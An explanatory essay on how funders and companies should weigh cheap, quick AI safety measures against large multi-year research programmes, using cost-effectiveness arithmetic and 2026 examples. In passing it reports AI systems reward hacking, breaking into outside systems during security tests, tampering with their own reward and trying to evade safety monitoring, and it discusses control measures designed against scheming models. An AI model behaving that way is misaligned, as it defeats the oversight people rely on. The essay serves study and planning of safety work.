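# How to divide AI safety funding and staff between cheap fast measures and large flagship programmes

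## What is being divided, and what makes the choice hard?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of aims that nobody meant to give them. Foundations, individual donors, governments and AI companies fund this work, and they have to divide both money and the working time of a fairly small number of specialists. Much of the argument among them is about how much should go to inexpensive measures that can be in place within months, and how much to large programmes that take years and may fail. The answer depends partly on when protections must be in place, which is unknown. Most people in the field equate that deadline with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

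Two efforts from 2026 show the range. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and learns from an automatic score. Some of the environments that supply these tasks had defects that let a model collect the score without doing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for roughly a month and rebuilt its review process. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairing them.

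Resolution is a new nonprofit research organisation whose founders come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Timaeus. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, it wants grounds for confidence that the system will behave well. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Their launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, describes the research as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail". *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving has granted them $160 million.

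### Two kinds of effort

A *cheap fast measure* is a safety measure that costs little relative to the budget and can be in use within about a year with known techniques. A *flagship programme* is a single effort that takes a large share of the budget, runs for years and yields little if stopped early. The two differ in cost, how long they take to deliver results, how easily they can be divided or reversed, and how widely their payoffs could vary.

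Whether a measure counts as cheap or large depends on the budget it is compared with. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created. That was more than a fifth of the fund's total, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts at just over £27 million, or $34 million. The same sum is less than 1% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is on track to commit to AI safety this year. Cash is also an incomplete measure inside a company, where the main loss from a month's freeze is the work engineers would otherwise have done.

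*Lead time* is the time between starting an effort and its first useful result. Anthropic repaired environments within weeks. Resolution has to hire people first and is two years from its planned size, although its founders expect some of their findings to improve the training of current models in the near term.

Some efforts are useful even if they are only partly finished, while others have to be completed. Each repaired environment helps on its own, so a company that stops halfway keeps half the benefit, but a proof with a missing step may be worth very little. Resolution falls between these cases. One of its bets could succeed alone, but the founders also expect partial success in one research area to fill gaps left by partial success in another. If they are right, half the organisation would achieve less than half as much.

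Reversibility matters because people will learn more as they go. A manager can lift a freeze in a day, but closing a research organisation after two years disperses a team whose members gave up other posts to join it, and the funder cannot recover the time.

A repair job has a narrow range of payoffs. Anthropic could be fairly sure that it would find some faults but not all of them. It reports that some flawed environments still got through and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. A flagship programme has a wide range of payoffs, with a good chance of achieving little and a small chance of achieving a great deal. Resolution's founders narrow that range somewhat by also counting it as useful to find evidence that alignment (making an AI system reliably do what people intend) is harder than the companies assume.

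Cheap measures are often fast, but some are slow, and some expensive ones are fast. A doctorate costs one modest stipend but takes four or five years. A book may cost a single salary and still appear too late. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank with a little over 35 staff, launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reports a maximum budget of $8 million, with an initial six- to seven-figure outlay in each of five states. Advertisements can reach voters within weeks of payment, though they may not change any law. Similarly, a research group with cash and a supplier can rent computing power long before it could recruit a team to match.

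Companies can do expensive work quickly too. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide push to harden its defences. Managers moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their ordinary work. The push looks like a flagship programme in cost but a quick fix in lead time. Someone who fears an early deadline has reason to care about lead time, while someone with a small budget has reason to care about cost. They will misunderstand each other if both use "short-term" for the work they favour.

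### Who makes the choice

Through their grants, foundations control which organisations come into being and how fast they grow. *AI safety funder bulletin* ranks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. Foundations can also choose how fast they move. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes approving a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) moved more slowly, with $10 million of exploratory grants in February, followed in July by a five-year, $100 million initiative on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

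Headline sums can overstate how much money is available for safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, up from about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this money also has to cover life sciences, jobs and community programmes.

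Individual donors control their own fortunes, but the largest often rely on advisers. One advisory organisation, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, designs giving strategies for major philanthropists and directs most of its money by recommending grants to them. The number of such donors may grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic had listed by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen suspects that several established donors also hold much of their wealth in AI, and that a fall in AI valuations would therefore shrink many safety budgets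 at once.

Governments have public money and, unlike donors, the power to make rules. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names the first recipients of money from The Alignment Project, which offers each project up to £1 million. Public programmes also run on their own schedules. According to the fund's page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

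Managers inside AI companies control things that no outside funder can buy directly, especially engineers' time, access to unreleased models and the training schedule. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation around them after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. That was a quick measure, but many of the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which cover security, safeguards, alignment and policy, need large efforts across departments.

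These people need not all divide their resources the same way. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very early deadlines, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on when transformative AI will arrive. The reasoning seems sound, because an engineer who can change a training run this month has an option that a student won't have for years.

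### Ideas for comparing options

The figures in the examples below are invented, except where a source is named.

*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose that a $2 million monitoring tool has a 90% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.1 *risk points*, and that a $100 million programme has a 5% chance of lowering it by 4 risk points. If failure achieves nothing, the expected values are

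- tool: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 risk points
- programme: 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 risk points

The programme reduces risk more in total, but the tool reduces it more per million dollars, by 0.045 points compared with 0.002. If a funder could buy fifty such tools, each as useful as the first, the tools would be the better choice.

Usually a funder cannot, because of *diminishing returns*, which means each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. If one reviewer finds 40 faulty training environments in a month, a second may add 20 and a third 10, because reviewers find the easiest faults first. Large programmes can be an exception at first, when a team achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size.

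*Marginal value* is the benefit of the next dollar or hour, as opposed to the average so far. The three reviewers have found about 23 faults each on average, but a fourth might find only five, and the decision to hire a fourth should be based on those five. A real example is OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to The Alignment Project, which the company said would let the fund support more of the projects it had already vetted. At the fund's usual £50,000 to £1 million per project, the gift pays for between six and about 120 of them. It is therefore worth what those extra projects achieve, which may be less than the fund's average if its selectors had already picked the best.

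*Displacement* means paying for work that someone else would otherwise have paid for. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. If one of them gave $1 million that another would otherwise have given, FAR.AI would have the same budget either way. The real effect of the first funder's million would be whatever the second funder did with the money it saved. Managers face the same problem when they assign a researcher to a task that a colleague was about to do anyway.

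*Timelines* are a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Someone who puts a 25% chance on arrival within three years should count a programme that needs four years as worthless in that quarter of cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, distinguishes the probability of an arrival date from *leverage*, the expected impact of a given effort if AI arrives then. The weight each case deserves depends on both. If an hour of work would achieve three times as much under early arrival as under late arrival, the 25% case carries as much weight as the other 75% (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1).

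### Three unknowns

People who accept all of these ideas still divide funding and staff differently because they use different estimates. They disagree mostly about how hard the problem is, how soon the deadline is and how scarce staff are.

Anthropic and Resolution's founders disagree about how hard AI safety is. Anthropic has found that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour, and it suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents. If most of the danger comes from such defects, careful and fairly ordinary engineering removes much of it. Resolution's founders regard most company methods as reactive, because nobody can tell from them when they will stop working. On that view, a hundred repairs could leave the main danger untouched. Anthropic does not claim that repairs are enough, and expects alignment to involve a very wide range of problems. One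 reason OpenAI gave for its grant was that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale. The dispute is over how much of the danger ordinary repairs can remove, and so far nobody has a way to measure that.

The deadline is just as uncertain. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but also that most of the foundation's grants are worth making even if it takes much longer. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives reasons to favour each kind of work. Near-term risks are easier to target, and people in the future won't be able to deal with them for us. However, later risks may be larger, and building capacity now may increase the total effort later. The page concludes that a mixture is probably best, which is plausible, but it gives no ratio. Funders also can't simply do the urgent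 work first and the slow work afterwards. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that some projects that pay off only on long timelines lose value with every year of delay.

The choice also depends on how difficulty and deadline combine. Large programmes suit a hard problem with a distant deadline, while quick measures suit an easy problem with a near one. If the problem is hard and the deadline is near, quick measures may be too weak and a large programme may finish too late. A funder who thinks this combination likely has to judge which shortfall is smaller.

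Staff are scarce. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. Resolution's founders admit that experienced researchers are in short supply and that their recruiting may make the shortage worse for others. A flagship programme therefore uses more than its grant money. It also takes 40 to 80 people away from other work, which for some of them would have been the quick repairs that an AI company or a government institute needs this year.

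## What can cheap fast measures achieve, and what do they miss?

Cheap fast measures mostly rely on techniques that engineers already understand. A company can monitor its models for misconduct, limit their network access or test them for dangerous skills without first making a new discovery. One such technique is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, estimated that a company could run thousands of probes in parallel at almost no extra cost. He thought that nobody had tried very hard to make them work. He accepts that probes need good training data, and that someone has to tune them to catch real problems without raising too many false alarms.

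Quick feedback makes mistakes easy to correct. Anthropic has described a training routine in which staff audit a model at several points during training, look for the rough cause of any warning sign, rewind to an earlier version and try again. Anthropic did much the same in February 2026, when staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had taught the habit and resumed. That loss was small, but the routine only works if someone spots the warning sign early. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

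Low cost also affects who will adopt a measure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving who later joined Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a leading company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical measures that its competitors might copy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes between getting more safety for each unit of usefulness a developer gives up and persuading the developer to give up more. Cheap measures do the first, which is often all a concerned employee can manage. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines a company where ten staff worry about catastrophic risk and management largely does not. Whatever the ten propose must cost little, use little computing power and make few demands on colleagues, or the company will reverse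 it.

### A plan for a company in a hurry

Hobbhahn wrote his plan under a similar constraint. He imagined an AI company that expects to build, by 2027, an AI that can replace one of its top researchers. The company will follow his advice but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He called the plan a low-effort post and hoped it would provoke better ones.

His assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Research on understanding and supervising advanced models produces no breakthroughs, so companies have only somewhat better versions of their present tools. Governments pass no major laws and sign no major treaties. The most capable systems keep roughly today's design, although people may lose the ability to read their step-by-step reasoning. Under these conditions, he sets two minimum requirements. Nobody, including the model itself, should be able to steal the model's weights (the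 numbers that make it up). And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If both requirements are met, the company can use that AI to work on the harder problems that come next.

He sorts the work into two layers. The first holds what he considers indispensable:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to what drives their actions
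- detailed monitoring of that reasoning and of what the models do
- *control* measures, which engineers design to hold even if a model is scheming
- a much better understanding of when and why models scheme
- evaluations strong enough to show whether the monitoring and control work
- strong physical and computer security.

If the reasoning stays readable, monitoring is the main defence and control the backup. If not, they change places.

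The second layer contains improved versions of ordinary alignment training, continued research into what happens inside models and how to supervise them, openness about safety plans, and a safety-first culture. Hobbhahn likes the fundamental research but ranks it lower because he thinks it is too risky to bet on solving the fundamentals first with only two or three years left. This ranking depends on his timeline, so someone who expects another decade could agree with him about every technique and still put the second layer first.

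The first layer is not all cheap, either. Hobbhahn wants companies to accept double the running cost in normal use, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes use, to keep reasoning readable. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse to pay that. He also doubts that anyone could complete the most demanding security recommendations in two or three years, so even a plan for a near deadline includes some security work that has to start long before a company needs it.

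Even keeping a model's reasoning readable takes ongoing work. By spring 2026 Anthropic had found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. This may teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Engineers traced the fault to misconfigured software and added protections during the month-long freeze.

One reader of Hobbhahn's post thought that readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough for the first AI that speeds up safety research. Hobbhahn conceded that he had overstated the certainty of catastrophe, and said he meant that leaving out a first-layer item would raise the risk above the level he thought acceptable. If the items are not all strictly necessary, a manager can rank them by what each adds for its cost.

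Another reader objected that the plan leaves out governments. Hobbhahn assumes that officials won't react in time, so he omits work that could make them react sooner or better, such as demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency preparation and proposals ready for when concern rises. The reader noted that official interest can jump suddenly, as it did after ChatGPT. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see such a plan in detail. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that works through four possible futures. They favour building an "off switch" and halting development, the option that depends on the fewest conditions, according to the essay's reading of their report. Briefings and draft proposals are as cheap and quick as most technical measures, so a near deadline is a poor reason to omit them.

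The time available for safety work also depends on political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out four plans for different levels of it. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and allows ten years of extensive safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its lead over competitors, which is two to nine months. In Plan D, a small internal team has limited computing power and minimal support. Hobbhahn's imaginary company belongs in Plan C, and Shlegeris's ten employees in Plan D. Cheap fast measures dominate under Plans C and D because little else is feasible, whereas under Plans A and B they would supplement larger efforts. A later Plan C roadmap, condensed in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, notes which decisions should change if events don't go as expected.

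### Repairs by automated researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how much safety research current models can do when a computer can score the result. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. After five more days and about $18,000, the AI researchers had closed 97%. But when staff tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks its AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

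In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, privacy violations, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of the model checked the code against the rules, which banned using test data and copying from stronger models. Each researcher then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor.

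A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified methods that significantly damaged its general abilities. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. This made it hard to win by overfitting to a single test.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, methods developed by automated researchers closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untreated model's safety score and a perfect one. For all ten alignment failures, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Running five automated researchers for the full 48 hours costs less than $1,000 in model usage, at roughly $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of training hardware.

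For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to propose a method and were paid $150 an hour. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on those the AI researchers overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for the average human proposal, but their best method outperformed the best human one by only 20%. The humans also had one attempt and could not revise it, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, AI researchers search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

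The August study also produced a better result at production scale than the April one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the ten chosen failures and comes from the kind of simulated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better than the title of Anthropic's blog post on the same work, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

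If a search for repairs costs a few thousand dollars or less, good tests become the main constraint. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise, so each failure needs several benchmarks. People have to design and validate them, and a funder could pay for that work now.

### Moving staff at short notice

A company can also redirect people quickly, as Anthropic did with the 150 product engineers in its security push. The push began almost four months before the company disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic, its exposure was growing faster than its defences because its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls did not suit. The engineers, joined by researchers who rotated out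 of model training, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, blocked outbound network traffic by default on computing clusters and made unexpected activity easier to see.

The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the incidents disclosed in July took place. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them. The company also responded quickly. By the end of August it had paused its external cyber evaluations, introduced an automatic monitor that can stop a run and alert a person, asked outside testers to follow new practices and resumed the evaluations. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused longer. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need for a safety pause as long as it followed its own guardrails.

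All of this is Anthropic's own account, published before a planned independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but the order of events is still informative. Managers redirected a large group within weeks towards dangers they had already recognised, but adding 150 engineers did not lead them to the weakness in outside testing.

### Failures without a test

Technical repairs have the same limitation. An automated researcher needs a score that it can try to raise, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, which would make each attempt to fix them slow and expensive. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

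*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) raises a deeper worry about tasks that lack a clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether an advanced AI is safe to deploy is one such task. Researchers can't safely release the AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much that evidence is worth.

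Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose each of ten studies has a one in five chance of missing a dangerous model. All ten will miss it about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰) if the studies are independent, but one time in five if they share a single blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs that do research to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Training them to win human approval also concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A long run of successful quick fixes could then make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

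Anthropic has some evidence that ordinary repairs can achieve more than this suggests. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that staff or monitors had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. None of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree in the same cyber simulations. Routine quality control can therefore remove a cause of severe misbehaviour as well as its symptoms. The experiment does not show how much danger remains once the bad environments are removed.

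Funders can expect a quick fix to reduce failures of a known kind, which may well be worth the money, but the fix is not evidence that unknown kinds are rare.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent harmful behaviour by their models, which damages the brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that follows those incentives will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a charity then does some of the safety work for free, the company can stop paying for it. The charity's money displaces the company's, so total safety work hardly changes, and the company may spend what it saves on faster AI development.

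The size of the loss depends on how likely the company was to do the work. Suppose that a foundation spends $1 million on a monitoring tool that appears to provide $1 million worth of safety, and that the company would have built the same tool anyway with 70% probability. The expected real value is

- (1 − 0.7) × $1,000,000 = $300,000

so an outside dollar buys 30% of its apparent value. If a public incident raises the probability to 90%, it buys only 10%. The incidents of summer 2026 have probably moved some kinds of safety work in that direction.

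A discount of this size matters most when two options are close. In the earlier comparison, the hypothetical $2 million tool lowered risk by 0.045 points per million dollars, against 0.002 for the large programme. After a 70% discount, the tool still lowers risk by 0.0135 points per million dollars, almost seven times as much as the programme. It would fall behind only if the company were more than about 96% likely to build it anyway.

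A more ambitious version of the argument is that visible incidents make companies and governments more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces incidents, and awareness then fades. If so, a donor who prevents small incidents may only be replacing effort that the incidents would have prompted. Ambitious alignment research, policy advocacy and methods for verifying treaties largely avoid this problem because they do not reduce the number of warning signs. Even someone who believes that quick fixes work might therefore prefer to fund these approaches.

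Under that version, funders would have to tolerate real harm now in the hope of a political response that may be late or badly designed. It also fails once AI systems are so capable that the first serious failure is irreversible. The commercial argument is stronger, and Anthropic's conduct partly supports it, since the company froze its environments and reassigned its engineers on its own initiative. But Anthropic also left a gap in outside testing until the incidents exposed it, and a government body, UK AISI, reported a further incident on 4 August. Outside funding probably achieves the most per dollar on problems that a company hasn't noticed or has little commercial reason to solve.

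Earlier adoption has value too, which the simple calculation ignores. Suppose that a tool would be useful for three years before the deadline, and that the company would, with 70% probability, have built it a year later. The outside dollar then buys the full value in 30% of cases and the first year's worth in the rest:

- 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓ ≈ 0.53

That is 53% of the apparent value instead of 30%. If the deadline falls within the first year, the company's own version would have come too late, so the dollar buys the full apparent value. Publishing a tool can raise its value further, because a competitor may adopt a free tool that it would never have developed itself. Chen and colleagues have released the code for their automated researchers, so other developers can run the same searches on their own models.

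Adoption can also change how a company behaves. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer that feels safer may take larger risks, which can partly cancel, fully cancel or outweigh the benefit. One reader commented that this can happen only if developers are already holding back, and did not think they were. That objection is weaker after a summer in which Anthropic paused training environments for safety reasons and required a better monitor before some of them could return. In such a case the monitor makes training safer but also allows more of it to go ahead, and a funder should count both effects.

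Quick measures can be worthwhile even if they only buy time. Hobbhahn wants monitoring and control to work until a trustworthy AI can do much of the remaining research, and does not expect them to work against systems far more capable than people. One of his readers answered that control works only until it fails, and that a plan for a near deadline should include more on alignment itself. So the value of the extra months depends on whether anyone is doing slower work that could be finished in that time.

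## What can a large programme do that small ones cannot?

A funder could pay for slow research through dozens of small grants to professors and teams of three, so anyone who prefers one large programme needs a reason to think that size itself helps. The usual reasons are that some work achieves nothing below a minimum scale, that groups can share expensive equipment, that long projects outlast short grants, and that senior people won't move for a small job. Each of these holds in some cases, but a funder can often get much of the benefit without building a large programme.

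### What size makes possible

A group needs a minimum scale when it must pay a large fixed cost before it gets any results. Security may be one such cost, since *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with outside researchers whose security is weak. To use invented figures, if adequate security cost $5 million a year, ten separate groups with $6 million each would have a total of $10 million left for research. If they merged, they would have $55 million. A group with only $4 million could not get the models at all.

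The claim that researchers need a critical mass of colleagues is less certain. Resolution's founders point out that if separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, there will be very few exchanges. Over three years there would be six, compared with about 150 for colleagues who meet weekly. Sixty people in one organisation also form 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 ÷ 2), compared with 270 in six separate groups of ten. But most of those pairs will have nothing useful to tell each other, and meetings take time from research. The founders' main evidence is that researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus worked well together. That supports putting those two groups in one building, but it is weak evidence that 60 people will do better than 20.

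Computing power is easier to share without a merger. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of it for AI safety research in Britain, spread evenly over five years (Carrillo 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). Each year's $50 million is worth more than The Alignment Project's entire £27 million, though presumably at Nvidia's own prices. The Alignment Project combines grants with computing power and mentoring from UK AISI's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Small teams can therefore use a large machine and still choose their own problems. An unreleased model is harder to share, because every extra team with access adds another way it could leak, so security is a better argument for a single organisation than computing power is.

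Short grants do rule out some work. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian studies within The Alignment Project, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second. A professor can begin a well-defined study with that, but can't promise a doctoral student four years' salary or start a project whose first result is three years away. However, funders choose a grant's length separately from its size. Giving a team of three $1 million a year for five years would cost about 3% of Resolution's grant. Some very large grants are also fairly short. Coefficient Giving is providing more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $68 million over three to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

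Senior researchers usually have secure posts and plenty of offers, so a small grant may not change what they do. Balsa Research, a small think tank that campaigns against an American shipping law, spent about $60,000 on two teams of academics. Neither has produced meaningful results so far, and Balsa has since brought more of its research in-house. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) publishes the think tank's explanation that economics students at prestigious institutions have so many options that one more source of money makes little difference to them. If students are that hard to attract, established professors are probably even harder.

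Resolution offers much more, including pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, although it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. But senior people will sometimes move for less. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in mathematics for Timaeus long before the $160 million grant. Coefficient Giving also needed only an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, start his institute for mathematicians. A good leader with a clear plan may attract senior colleagues to a programme a tenth of Resolution's size.

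### Rare large successes

Karnofsky (2016) made a more general argument for ambitious grants in *Hits-based giving*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure. It wanted to do as much good as possible in expectation, so a few enormous successes could justify many grants that achieved nothing. He compared this approach to certain kinds of for-profit investing. He also warned that overconfidence and ignorance would be extremely damaging, and that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others.

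This is an argument for accepting risk, and it can favour many small bets as much as one large one. Suppose that $100 million buys either one project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, or ten projects that each have a 10% chance of producing 10 units. The expected values are equal:

- one large project: 0.1 × 100 = 10 units
- ten small projects: 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 units

The large project has a 90% chance of producing nothing. If the small projects' outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). The large project has the higher expected value only if its size raises its chance of success or its payoff by proportionally more than its cost. In research, the small projects may come out ahead instead, because a good idea can be worth as much from a cheap team as from an expensive one. If each small project could also produce 100 units, and their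 successes added up, the ten together would have ten times the expected value of the large one.

At least one of Coefficient Giving's small grants has been a hit. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes MATS as one of the foundation's most important grantees. The foundation chose this example knowing how it had turned out, so it is evidence that small grants can produce hits, but not of how often they do. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

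### Projects that spend $100 million a year

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued for larger projects in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'* (2021). Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, then had more funding than it could easily use. Todd observed that most of the movement's projects could use around $10 million a year, and that its largest projects from before 2015 were still among its largest. He wanted projects that could use $100 million a year. He argued that three of these would do more good in total than ten medium-sized ones, even if each dollar achieved a third less.

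Let $1 million in a medium-sized project produce one unit of benefit. Then

- ten medium-sized projects: 10 × $10 million = $100 million, producing 100 units
- three large projects: 3 × $100 million = $300 million, producing 300 × ⅔ = 200 units

The total doubles only because the spending triples. With the same $100 million, one large project would produce about 67 units, compared with 100 from the ten medium-sized ones.

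Todd's conclusion therefore depends on what the other $200 million could achieve elsewhere. If it could produce 100 units, or half a unit per million dollars, the two plans would tie. The large projects are better when the next-best use of money is less than half as cost-effective as the medium-sized projects. That was easy to believe when money was going unspent. A funder with twenty more proposals as good as the first ten should fund those instead, and would get 300 units in total.

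Todd also thought that leaders and good ideas were scarcer than money. Spending $300 million a year takes 30 capable leaders if each project spends $10 million, and three if each spends $100 million, although fewer people can run an organisation that large. He expected large projects to have side benefits, such as trained staff and wider public awareness.

Others replied that spending is a cost and that only impact matters. *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which cost far less than $100 million but may have had enough impact to justify spending that much. The essay still encourages people to look for large projects, because a movement used to small budgets had neglected them and because running them is a skill that improves with practice.

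One reader illustrated the point with an imaginary budget of $2 billion and these options:

| Option | Cost | Units of impact | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Large project | $100 million | 200,000 | $500 |
| Very large project | $1 billion | 300,000 | $3,333 |
| Fallback | any amount | 1 for every $2,000 | $2,000 |

The funder can buy each project once, and can spend $200,000 to search for another like any of them. If it buys the small and large projects, finds and buys a second small one, and puts the rest into the fallback, it gets 1,151,800 units. If it finds and buys a second large project instead, it gets 1,300,850 (the reader's total is higher because of an addition error). The small project is five times as cost-effective as the large one, but a second large project adds more because the small one can absorb only $100,000. Size is an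 advantage only if the project beats the fallback. The very large project is not worth buying, because the fallback would produce more for the same $1 billion (500,000 units).

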